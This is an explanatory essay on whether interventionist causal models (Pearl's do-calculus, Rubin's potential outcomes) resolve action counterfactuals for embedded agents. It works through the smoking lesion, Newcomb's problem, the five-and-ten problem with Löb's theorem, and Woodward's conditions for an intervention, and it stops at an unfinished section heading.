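# Do Interventionist Causal Models Resolve the Counterfactual Problems of Embedded Agents?

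## What is an action counterfactual, and how do causal models define one?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is a program that acts on the environment containing its computer. To choose between acts, such an agent must compare what would happen under each, including those it will not take. An action counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if the agent took a given act.

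The subject lies between decision theory, which studies how to choose well, and the theory of causation, where statisticians and computer scientists have defined "what would happen if" precisely. The two definitions that dominate current practice are the computer scientist Judea Pearl's, based on interventions on a causal model, and the statistician Donald Rubin's, based on potential outcomes. Both were developed for treatments, policies and experiments, where one party sets a variable and another responds. It is much less clear that they suit an agent that is part of the system it acts on and whose choice others may already have predicted.

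### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with it only by pressing buttons and seeing pixels, so for his purposes the game is a function. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but he knows what each sequence of button presses would do in each of them. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. He can therefore choose well by going through the possible inputs and picking the one with the highest reward, written argmax_a f(a).

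Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Nobody gives her a function from actions to outcomes. Her action is itself a fact about the environment, and since she will take only one, there seems to be only one course of events to talk about. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of an agent in her position. It has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store a complete model of it. It can reason about itself and improve itself. And it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. These properties are related. For example, a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, which make it hard to say where the agent's output enters the world.

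Much of the standard theory of rational choice describes agents like Alexei. A well-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which weighs every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not be part of any environment it considers.

It is hard to see how Emmy could get by without action counterfactuals. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, observes that every account of rational behaviour presupposes knowledge of how the world would change under alternative acts. To calculate an act's expected utility, decision theorists usually multiply each possible outcome's utility by the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent performed the act, then add up the results. They have written a great deal about the utilities but, in Pearl's view, rather little about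 that probability, where the difficulty lies in interpreting the "if".

The "if ... then" of elementary logic cannot define an action counterfactual, because it counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false. *Decision theory*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of a piece of butter that somebody ate yesterday and nobody ever heated. "If that butter had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" sounds true, and the same sentence with "would not have melted" sounds false, but elementary logic treats both as true. In the same way, it treats any claim about what would follow from an action as true if the agent does not take that action.

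Conditional probability avoids some mistakes in evaluating actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. She ignores that studying raises her chance of passing. If she uses the probability of passing given that she studies, she gets the right advice. But conditional probability also includes correlations that don't reflect what an act causes. Pearl gives the standard absurd examples: patients would avoid the doctor to make it less likely that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

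### Graphs, equations and interventions

Studying improves exam results, but adjusting a barometer does not change the weather. Probabilities alone do not distinguish the two cases. Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that we cannot learn from a table of how often symptoms and diseases occur together whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. We have to add causal assumptions, and we need a notation for them.

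Ordinary equations don't show which variable causes which. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright would write y = βx + u, with x for the severity of a disease, y for the severity of a symptom and u for everything else that affects the symptom. Rearranging this gives x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom produced the disease. Wright therefore drew a diagram beside the equation, with an arrow from disease to symptom. The modern causal graph descends from his diagram. It consists of variables and arrows, without cycles, and each arrow stands for direct causal influence. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because drawing it only allows for an influence of some strength, while leaving it out commits the modeller to there being none.

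A structural causal model supplies the equations behind the graph. It gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for whatever else affects that variable and that the modeller leaves unexplained. A standard example in decision theory is the smoking lesion, which goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them inclined to smoke and also tends to give them cancer, so smokers get cancer more often than other people do. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, sets the story out as a structural model, with G for the lesion, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility. With the small complications removed (he lets smoking harm some people, and lets tastes vary), it looks like this:

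G = f_G(ε_G)
A = f_A(G, ε_A)
Y = f_Y(G, ε_Y)
U = f_U(A, Y)

The ε's are the error terms, which the modeller assumes are independent of one another. If another factor affected both smoking and cancer, the modeller would have to add it as a separate variable.

An intervention, written do(A=a), replaces the equation that determines A with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged. This assumes autonomy, meaning that each equation describes a mechanism that keeps working the same way when another is changed. Most of what an interventionist learns from a model depends on this assumption, but Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main frameworks, that it can fail. Giving patients a drug may change how they behave or how they report their symptoms, and then the old equation for the outcome no longer holds.

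The same operation has a simple form in terms of probabilities. When a graph has no cycles and the error terms are independent, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For lesion, smoking and cancer that is

P(g, a, y) = P(g) × P(a | g) × P(y | g).

Under do(A=a), the factor for A drops out, and A takes the value a wherever it appears in the remaining factors:

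P(g, y | do(A=a)) = P(g) × P(y | g).

This is the truncated factorisation formula. Wang and colleagues trace it to a 1986 paper by Robins, and report that Pearl and another group rediscovered it independently under other names.

How does this differ from conditioning? Allow for a moment that smoking might affect cancer, and write out both quantities:

P(y | A=a) = Σ_g P(g | a) × P(y | a, g)
P(y | do(A=a)) = Σ_g P(g) × P(y | a, g)

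The two lines differ only in the weight on each value of the lesion. Conditioning on smoking changes these weights because smoking is evidence about the lesion, while intervening leaves them as they were. When the act and the outcome have no common cause, the two calculations agree, which is why the student with the exam could safely use conditional probabilities.

### Potential outcomes

Rubin's approach defines the same counterfactual for individual units. The potential outcome U(a) is the value U would take for a particular unit, such as a patient or an agent, if its action were set to a. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974. A smoker has two potential outcomes, U(1) for smoking and U(0) for abstaining, but only U(1) can be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Linking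 potential outcomes to data takes further assumptions, but defining them requires no graph or equations.

Given a structural model, though, potential outcomes come for free. Fix the values of all the error terms, and the equations settle everything about one unit. Sjölander in fact proposes that this is what an agent is in such a model: one particular setting of the error terms, written ε for short. Now replace the equation for A by the constant a and work out the utility:

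U(a, ε) = f_U(a, f_Y(f_G(ε_G), ε_Y)).

That is the unit's potential outcome. Averaging it over the population gives

E[U(a)] = Σ_ε p(ε) × U(a, ε).

Compare E[U | do(A=a)]. By definition this is the mean of U in the altered model, the one where A = a has taken the place of the old equation. The alteration touches one equation and leaves the distribution p(ε) alone. For each ε, the altered equations produce exactly U(a, ε). So the mean is again Σ_ε p(ε) × U(a, ε), and

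E[U | do(A=a)] = E[U(a)].

Pearl's notation and Rubin's therefore refer to the same number whenever both are based on the same structural model, so an agent that ranks acts by their average results gets the same ranking with either.

Potential outcomes can express things that do-notation cannot, such as what U(1) would have been among people who in fact abstained. In an example from Wang and colleagues, someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. On average, calling heads is neither better nor worse than calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000. Wang and colleagues reserve the word "counterfactual" for this backward-looking comparison, while decision theorists tend to use it for the average effect of an intervention as well. An agent deciding before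 it has seen the coin wants the average over tosses.

Strictly, "do-calculus" is a set of three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed data, given a causal graph, though many people also use the name for this whole apparatus. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012), two teams proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that if repeated use of them cannot remove the do from an expression for a causal effect, then the graph and the observed data do not determine that effect. The rules require a graph as a premise, so an agent without one could not begin to apply them.

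### The smoking lesion in numbers

Take 1,000 people, 200 of them with the lesion. The figures are invented.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 160 | 40 |
| No lesion | 40 | 760 |

Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

First condition on the act. Among the 200 smokers, 144 of those with the lesion and 4 of those without it get cancer, which makes 148, or 74%. Among the 800 abstainers the count is 36 plus 76, or 14%. Hence

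E[U | A=1] = 10 − 74 = −64
E[U | A=0] = −14

and abstaining looks better by 50.

Now intervene. Make all 1,000 people smoke, and 200 of them still have the lesion, so 180 plus 80 get cancer, which is 26%. Make all of them abstain, and the figure is again 26%. Hence

E[U | do(A=1)] = 10 − 26 = −16
E[U | do(A=0)] = −26

and smoking is better by 10. The potential outcomes agree person by person. Someone who is going to get cancer has U(1) = −90 and U(0) = −100, someone who isn't has 10 and 0, and everybody gains 10 by smoking.

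Most writers accept the second answer. A person who gives up cigarettes in this world loses a pleasure and gains only more favorable evidence about their genes.

Sjölander notes that when an agent strictly follows a decision theory, the theory and the agent's beliefs determine the act. If the lesion affects neither of these, it cannot affect whether that agent smokes. The correlation in the table must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, so an agent who calculates what to do has some reason to wonder whether the table applies to them. This oddity matters more once the agent is itself part of the model.

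### Newcomb's problem

Few people find the smoking lesion troubling, but Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised, has divided decision theorists since the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor (someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast) put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The agent knows all of this, but not what the forecast was.

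Conditioning on each act gives

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through the same case and gives the expected payoff of one-boxing as $999,000. This is a slip, since the paper later gives $990,000 for the same odds and prizes. At these stakes, conditioning favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, far below the 99% assumed here.

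To intervene, one needs a graph. In the usual one, the agent's predisposition influences both the act and the prediction, the prediction settles what is in the opaque box, and the act and the contents together fix the payoff. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction came first. Setting the act therefore leaves the probability that the box is full where it was. Call that probability p:

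one box: p × $1,000,000
both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever p is. The agent doesn't even need an opinion about p to see it.

These two calculations define the two classical decision theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act a with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, E[U | A=a]. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility when only the act's effects are allowed to vary with it. In a structural model, this expected utility is E[U | do(A=a)], or equally E[U(a)]. Given the figures above, an EDT agent abstains from smoking and takes one box, while a CDT agent smokes and takes both boxes. In both theories, the agent calculates expected utility from its own model of its situation, which may be wrong.

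CDT is older than Pearl's graphs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that one should replace the probability of a state given an act by the probability that the state would obtain if one performed the act, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked this out in print in 1978. Skyrms did without conditionals of that kind. His formula splits the world into factors K that the agent cannot influence and factors C that it can, and weighs each K by its plain probability:

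EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K, a) × U(C, K, a).

If K is the lesion and C is cancer, this is the same interventional calculation as in the last section, including the unconditional weight on the lesion. The graph adds a systematic way to tell which factors count as K.

Pearl considers the argument between the two theories settled because structural causal models now define the probability in the expected-utility formula. That seems right for the barometer and the doctor's waiting room, but Newcomb's problem is harder to settle this way. Its graph has the same shape as the graph for the smoking lesion, with the predisposition in place of the lesion, and the arithmetic is the same. Yet many people who would smoke in the lesion case want to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. They understand the calculation but question whether a prediction that tracks the agent's reasoning belongs in the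 model in the same way as a lesion does. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a third theory, hold that it does not, because a predictor builds a model of the agent and a lesion doesn't. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already either in the box or not, and that one-boxers get rich only because the predictor rewards irrational people.

### Four tests

To be what an embedded agent needs, an exact definition of "what would happen if the agent did a" should also pass four tests.

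1. The counterfactual must be defined for acts the agent knows it will not take. Emmy can study herself, and she may become certain of her choice before she makes it. Conditional probability gives out at that point, because the probability of anything given an event of probability zero is undefined.

2. It must apply to an agent made of physical parts. Writing do(A=a) takes for granted a variable A with an equation of its own to replace. Emmy has no labelled output channel, so somebody has to decide which part of the physical story counts as her act.

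3. It must give defensible advice when others predict or copy the agent. Much depends here on where one intervenes. The LessWrong essay *Decision theory* shows that Pearl's method gives two-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the agent sets its act, and one-boxing if it sets its inner workings or the output of the computation it is running.

4. The agent must be able to obtain the model from inside. In both examples above, the author of the story supplied the graph and the numbers. Pearl holds that causal assumptions, unlike statistical ones, cannot be verified even in principle without experimental control, and the only experiments open to an embedded agent are its own acts.

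## Can an intervention describe an action the agent knows it will not take?

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. It should take the $10 bill. But suppose it knows its own source code, or otherwise knows itself well enough to be certain which bill it will take. What should it think would happen if it took the other one? This is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use as their main illustration of the trouble with action counterfactuals. The choice is deliberately trivial. The agent knows everything about its situation and only has to pick the larger amount, so any failure must come from how it reasons about the action it doesn't take.

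### Conditioning on an act with probability zero

An agent that follows EDT compares E[U | A=5] with E[U | A=10]. If it is certain that it will take the five, then P(A=10) = 0, and

P(U=10 | A=10) = P(U=10 and A=10) / P(A=10) = 0/0.

The expected utility of taking the ten is undefined, so the agent cannot rank it above or below taking the five. If the agent ignores acts of probability zero, it takes the five because no other act is left to consider. An agent that began certain it would take the ten would take the ten by the same rule. In both cases, the agent's expectation about its own action determines its choice, regardless of the size of the bills.

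An agent can become this certain under ordinary assumptions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will take exactly one act, so a sufficiently accurate description of the environment gives every other act probability zero. Standard Bayesian theory has the same result, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a known program returns. Real agents cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, so they may remain unsure of their own choice for a while, but nothing guarantees that they will.

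### A proof that the ten is worth nothing

Division by zero is at least easy to notice. Demski and Garrabrant are more worried about an agent that reasons by logic, gets a definite answer and is wrong. In their example the agent and its universe are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code. (They do this by quining, a standard trick that lets a program contain a description of itself.) In outline:

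```
A():
    for a long but limited time, look for proofs of sentences like
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The universe pays out whatever the agent returns. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because five is not better than ten, so one would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take the $10 by default.

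The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □S for "S is provable" in some formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. Löb showed that if the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. In symbols,

□(□S → S) → □S.

If a system's axioms are sound, everything it can prove is true, so "if S is provable, then S" is true for every sentence S. Yet, as a writer in Inference points out, the system can prove this conditional only for sentences S that it can already prove.

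The proof needs three facts about provability. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set them out in a 1939 textbook, according to the lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency*, and Löb later streamlined them:

(a) if X is provable, then □X is provable
(b) □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y)
(c) □X → □□X

It also needs a self-referential sentence L, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then S". Formally, the system proves L ↔ (□L → S). Suppose it also proves □S → S. Then it proves each of these lines:

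1. □L → □(□L → S), from the definition of L with (a) and (b)
2. □L → (□□L → □S), from line 1 and (b)
3. □L → □S, from line 2 and (c)
4. □L → S, from line 3 and the supposition that □S → S
5. L, because line 4 is what L amounts to
6. □L, from line 5 and (a)
7. S, from lines 4 and 6

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The agent fails as follows.

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent's search turns up a proof with x > y, and the agent returns 5.
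2. The universe therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not return 10. The second half of S is an "if ... then" with a false first part, so it is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. This argument used only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out too, and □S → S is provable.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

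Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though its logic is valid. The agent returns 5, so "if it returns 10, the universe returns 0" is vacuously true, as is any "if ... then" sentence about heating Goodman's butter, which nobody ever heated. The sensible sentence, "if it returns 10, the universe returns 10," is also provable from the universe's code. The two sentences are consistent, because together they imply only that the agent does not return 10. The agent cannot correct itself by reasoning further, which only confirms the proof, or by learning, since it never takes the ten and so never sees what it would have received.

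Löb's theorem often causes trouble for agents that trust their own reasoning too much. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief meet the theorem's conditions once they allow self-referential sentences. In a logic with the usual axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, the agent then knows every sentence, including the false ones. The five-and-ten agent makes no such general assumption, but it can prove "if provable, then true" for this one sentence because its code responds to a proof of the sentence by taking the action that makes it true.

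The agent searches for a limited time, while Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version of the theorem for reasoners with bounded resources, so the time limit alone does not block the argument.

The order of the search also matters. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step from "S is provable" to "the agent takes the five". The agent might first find a proof that favours the ten and act on that, and it can't prove in advance that this won't happen. The objection fails against the program above, which acts only on proofs that favour the five and continues past any others. But this makes the program look rigged, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". A more even-handed agent would act on whichever proof it found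 first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, since the sensible sentence has a very short proof. However, if the universe were swapped for one that behaves identically but is harder to predict, the sensible proof would get longer while the spurious one hardly would, so the agent would again find the spurious proof first.

So the failure does not always happen, but an agent that gets the right answer only because of the order in which it checks proofs hasn't understood its options very well. Some designers keep the proof search and add safeguards, as in proof-based updateless decision theory, though the Troll Bridge puzzle is a problem for some of these designs. A structural causal model handles the problem differently.

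### The same choice as a structural model

The model needs two variables and two equations:

A := the output of the agent's program
U := A

To evaluate taking the ten, we replace the equation for A with A := 10 and keep the equation for U, which gives U = 10. The same operation with the five gives U = 5. In Rubin's notation, U(10) = 10 and U(5) = 5, so the agent takes the ten.

This calculation does not use the probability of A=10, so that probability can be zero. The equation for U gives a payoff for every value of A, including values that A never takes. The altered model also contains no contradiction, even if the agent can prove that its program returns 5, because the intervention removes the equation that tied A to the program. A can therefore be set to 10 without assuming that the program returns 10.

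The calculation works because the structural model specifies the payoff equation separately from the joint probabilities of A and U. The truncated factorisation formula is not enough on its own, because it includes the factor P(u | a), and computing that factor from the joint probabilities gives 0/0 again. An agent that had only a record of its own past choices, all of them fives, could not have recovered the payoff equation from that record.

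The proof-searching agent lacked that ingredient. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2009) makes the general point with a small circuit. A multiplier sets Y = 2X, and an adder sets Z = Y + 1. If we delete the first equation and set Y to 0, Z becomes 1 whatever X is. But if we rewrite the two equations as an algebraically equivalent pair, neither is "the equation for Y" any more, and we cannot tell which one to delete.

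The five-and-ten problem has the same feature. Suppose the agent does take the five, and compare two pairs of equations:

A = 5, U = A
A = 5, U = 10 − A

Both pairs have the same single solution, A = 5 and U = 5, so they are equivalent as descriptions of what actually happens. Replacing A = 5 with A = 10 gives U = 10 in the upper pair and U = 0 in the lower pair. The equation U = 10 − A is the spurious sentence S written as arithmetic, in which taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays nothing. An agent that has A = 5 among its premises has no logical reason to prefer one pair to the other. A structural model does distinguish them, because only U = A describes the mechanism that pays the agent.

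Comparing interventions also prevents an agent's prediction of its own action from leading it to a worse choice. Whether the agent starts out certain that it will take the five or certain that it will take the ten, it calculates that the ten would pay more and takes it, so only the second belief turns out to be true. With conditioning or proof search, an agent could take the five because it believed that it would.

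The intervention can also be one that nobody will ever carry out. Pearl notes that we cannot control the moon's motion, yet the theory of gravitation lets us predict what would happen to the tides if a meteor struck the moon. He counts this as an advantage over David Lewis's account, in which a counterfactual depends on what happens in the possible world most similar to ours where the supposition holds. Pearl argues that people may disagree about which world is most similar, whereas a structural model relies on what we know about how variables affect one another. In the five-and-ten problem, that knowledge is a single equation, and it gives the right answer for an act that the agent is certain not to perform. Neither conditional probability nor the logician's "if ... then" can do this, and it seems to be the best argument for interventions as an account of action counterfactuals.

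### Why a little uncertainty does not help

A defender of conditioning might reply that nobody is certain what they will do. Even an agent that knows its own code perfectly cannot be certain that the hardware will run it correctly. If there is any chance that the agent will take the ten, the expectation conditional on taking it is defined.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often doesn't work. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case. Second, a conditional expectation can be defined but not sensible. For example, an agent may be confident that it always takes the left-hand path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then associates the right-hand path with being damaged, so it keeps left. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent almost always takes the worse action, and if it learned that it had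 taken the better one, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

The five-and-ten problem can be adapted to show the size of the mistake, again with invented figures. Suppose the agent takes the five unless a cosmic ray hits it, which has a chance of one in a million. A hit makes it take the ten and also does $100 worth of damage. Let R be 1 if there is a hit and 0 if not:

A := 10 if R = 1, and 5 otherwise
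U := A − 100R

Conditioning on each act gives

E[U | A=5] = 5
E[U | A=10] = 10 − 100 = −90.

The agent takes the five, so it remains true that only damaged agents take the ten. As long as cosmic rays are the only reason the agent ever takes the ten, the second figure is −90 whether the chance of a hit is one in a million or one in three.

Intervening on each act gives

E[U | do(A=5)] = 5 − 0.0001 = 4.9999
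E[U | do(A=10)] = 10 − 0.0001 = 9.9999.

The ray now plays the same role as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. It influences both the act and the payoff, and intervening on the act does not change its probability. Soares and Fallenstein similarly object that conditioning brings in facts about what might actually cause the agent to take the act, even though those facts have no bearing on what the act would achieve.

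An intervention avoids this problem only if the arrows in the causal graph are right. Suppose instead that a technician charges $100 for an inspection whenever the agent takes the ten, whether or not the agent is damaged. The cost is now an effect of the act, so intervening gives −$90 for the ten, and the agent is right to take the five. In both stories, every agent that takes the ten loses $100, so the correlation between taking the ten and losing money is the same. An agent with the wrong graph would confidently get the wrong answer. It might try to find the right graph by occasionally forcing itself to take the ten at random, but a random act may have different consequences from a deliberate one.

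### The hole for the agent

The structural model has done well so far, but someone had to construct it first. Demski and Garrabrant observe that solving a decision problem means finding an agent that does well when plugged into it. To consider plugging in different agents, we must already have divided the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". They say that making this division is most of the work.

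The equation U := A accepts any value of A and returns a payoff, so it is the function from acts to outcomes that Emmy lacked. With it, she can go through her options just as Alexei does.

The universe program takes no input and always returns the same number, which is 5 if the agent takes the five. Suppose a programmer shortens the whole program to "return 5". The new program has the same output, but the agent no longer appears in it. Its structural equation is U := 5, so do(A=10) leaves the payoff at 5. The intervention gives the right answer for the original program because the modeller reads the mention of A() as a place where a different value could go, although the program's output doesn't require that reading.

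The LessWrong essay *Decision theory* contains a milder case. It evaluates "if last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers" by keeping the day at Wednesday, setting the weather to sunny, ignoring the season's usual influence on the weather, and recalculating the crowd. The essay acknowledges that it skips the step of translating the English sentence into a list of variables to change. That step is easy in the beach example, but it may be nearly the whole problem for an agent reasoning about itself.

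Proposed repairs to the proof-searching agent draw a similar complaint. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a commenter works out that one fix succeeds because the proof system's axioms do not include the agent's source code, without which the system cannot complete the spurious proof. The commenter says this seems to solve the problem by "reintroducing a cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. Deleting the equation for A does the same thing in a causal model. In both cases, the agent avoids the problem by setting aside what it knows about how it will decide.

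One can regard this as a defect, since interventionists define action counterfactuals by assuming the function that Emmy lacks. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent cannot observe its functional relationship with its environment from the inside, because it sees only the act it takes and what follows.

Pearl would reply that this problem is not specific to agents. If we include the entire universe in a model, he says, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. Scientists therefore study one piece of the universe and treat the rest as background. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person looking at an object and moving a hand. Taken as a whole, the scene is a mass of particles obeying symmetric equations. If we study the object, the motion of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle. If we study the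 brain, the light causes the hand to move. The direction of causation depends on which piece we choose to study, and every causal model involves such a choice. On this view, requiring that choice is no more a fault in interventions than requiring a probability distribution is in EDT.

This seems right as a defence of the definition. The proof-searching agent had the full source code of its universe, far more information than any real agent gets, and still took the $5. It needed to know which parts of the code to hold fixed while it varied its act, and more ordinary facts would not have supplied that. Demski and Garrabrant do not conclude that action counterfactuals are an illusion. They point out that people manage to take the $10. Someone who imagines taking the $5 may come up with something absurd, such as having gone blind, but still sees that it would be worse. Intelligent agents do something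 when they make such comparisons, and calling the counterfactuals subjective does not explain what they are doing.

But Pearl's scientist usually stands outside the part of the world under study, while Emmy is inside the world she is modeling and has to separate herself from the rest of it. How much this matters depends on what else is connected to her. In the five-and-ten problem, only the payoff depends on what the agent does, so deleting the equation for A does no harm. Suppose instead that another program had read the agent's code the day before and had replaced the $10 bill with blank paper if it expected the agent to reach for it. The deletion would leave that program's forecast unchanged, even in the case where the agent takes the ten.

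## Is an agent's own decision an intervention?

Holding that forecast fixed would be right if the agent's choice came from a source the other program had not examined. In a randomised drug trial, a coin decides who gets the drug. Nothing about the patients affects the coin, so researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug. Applying do(A=a) to an agent's own act seems to treat the agent's decision like that coin, but decisions have causes, and a predictor may know them.

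### Four conditions

The philosopher James Woodward, in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), sets out what it takes for something to count as an intervention. Let I be a candidate, such as the coin in the trial. I is an intervention on A with respect to U if

1. I causes A;
2. I overrides A's other causes, so that for some values of I, A depends on I alone;
3. I affects U only through A, if at all;
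4. I is independent of U's other causes, meaning those that don't work through A.

Many ordinary decisions qualify as interventions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern, 2016) describes Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. People with yellowish skin tend to be tired, because iron deficiency causes both. If Moriah decides to dye her skin, it turns yellowish whatever her iron level is. The decision could make her tired only by changing her skin color, and iron deficiency doesn't make people want to dress as zombies. She can therefore ignore the correlation between yellowish skin and fatigue.

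Now take an agent in Newcomb's problem, and let I be the decision that ends her deliberation.

The first condition holds, since she takes the boxes she decides to take. The second holds too, at least formally. Given her decision, her character makes no further difference to what she takes. But her character hasn't lost its influence over the act, the way a patient's wishes do when a coin assigns the treatment. It works through the decision. The third condition holds because of the timing. Her decision comes too late to change what is in the box, so it can affect her winnings only through the act. (If the predictor had listened to her deliberate and filled the box afterwards, this condition would fail as well.)

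The fourth condition fails because the contents of the box affect her winnings without working through her act, and her decision is closely correlated with them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the box is full in 99% of the cases where the agent decides to take one box and in 1% of the cases where she decides to take both. The predictor does this by learning beforehand about something that also shapes her decision, perhaps her disposition or the way she usually reasons. She could make her decision independent of the box's contents by secretly tossing a coin, if the predictor couldn't foresee the toss. But the predictor would be right about coin-tossers only half the time, so at most one agent in fifty can decide this way if the predictor is to be right 99% of the time overall.

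### What the two sides condition on

This failure matters for an influential account of the dispute between EDT and CDT, Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They argue that much of the debate is misplaced. In their view, both sides could choose the option with the highest conditional expected utility, but they disagree about what to condition on. An EDT agent conditions on the act itself, and a CDT agent on an intervention that brings the act about.

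To see how one rule can give both answers, we need the causal Markov condition, an assumption behind nearly all work with causal graphs. It requires each variable to be independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes. An intervention has no causes in the graph, so it is simply independent of everything it does not influence. In Newcomb's problem that includes the prediction. With p again for the probability that the box is full,

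P(full | A = one box) = 0.99
P(full | A = both boxes) = 0.01
P(full | I = one box) = P(full | I = both boxes) = p.

The first two lines lead to one-boxing and the last to two-boxing, as before. So a one-boxer and a two-boxer could agree on every principle of rational choice and disagree only about what happens causally when someone decides. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether agents should see themselves as intervening.

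In his book *Causality*, Pearl separates "acts" from "actions". An act is something an observer explains by the agent's beliefs, temperament and circumstances, so it is evidence about all of them. An action is an option the agent is still considering. In his lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl calls these a compelled act and a free act, respectively. He adds in a short verse that the evidence an act provides about its motives "should never be used to help one decide" whether to choose it. He does not think that decisions are uncaused. In the same slides, he describes free will as an illusion and asks what computation produces it and what use it has.

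Treating a decision as an intervention might be useful when an agent considers a new action. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of *Causality*, Pearl (2013) holds that causal models serve mainly to evaluate actions that nobody anticipated when building the model. An agent considering such an action has no record of past cases to condition on. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has also defended evaluating acts as if they were interventions, even when an observer would see the decision as part of a causal chain.

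An agent in Newcomb's problem naturally sees her options as open while deliberating, but she also has an observer's evidence. She knows the predictor's record and has no reason to think herself an exception to it. Pearl's distinction between the deliberator's and the observer's view of a choice doesn't explain why she should disregard what she knows as an observer.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern constructs a reply for the two-boxer. Perhaps a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the situation, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then admit that she is probably not making a genuine choice, but choose for the case in which she is. Stern explores a strict version, in which all the options must have equal chances just before a genuine choice. He thinks this would solve several problems, though he doesn't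 commit to it. This requirement would be awkward for many embedded agents. For example, the program in the five-and-ten problem would never make a genuine choice, because its code settles which bill it takes.

Michael Dummett argued in 1986 that deciding doesn't require this kind of freedom. As Stern quotes him, Dummett grants that believing the predictor already knows what I will do may fill me with despair, but the belief neither helps me decide nor excuses me from deciding. I still don't know which boxes I will take, and I will take the ones I decide on. That seems enough for a decision, and it also applies to a deterministic program, as long as the program has not yet computed its output.

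### Agents who should be unsure

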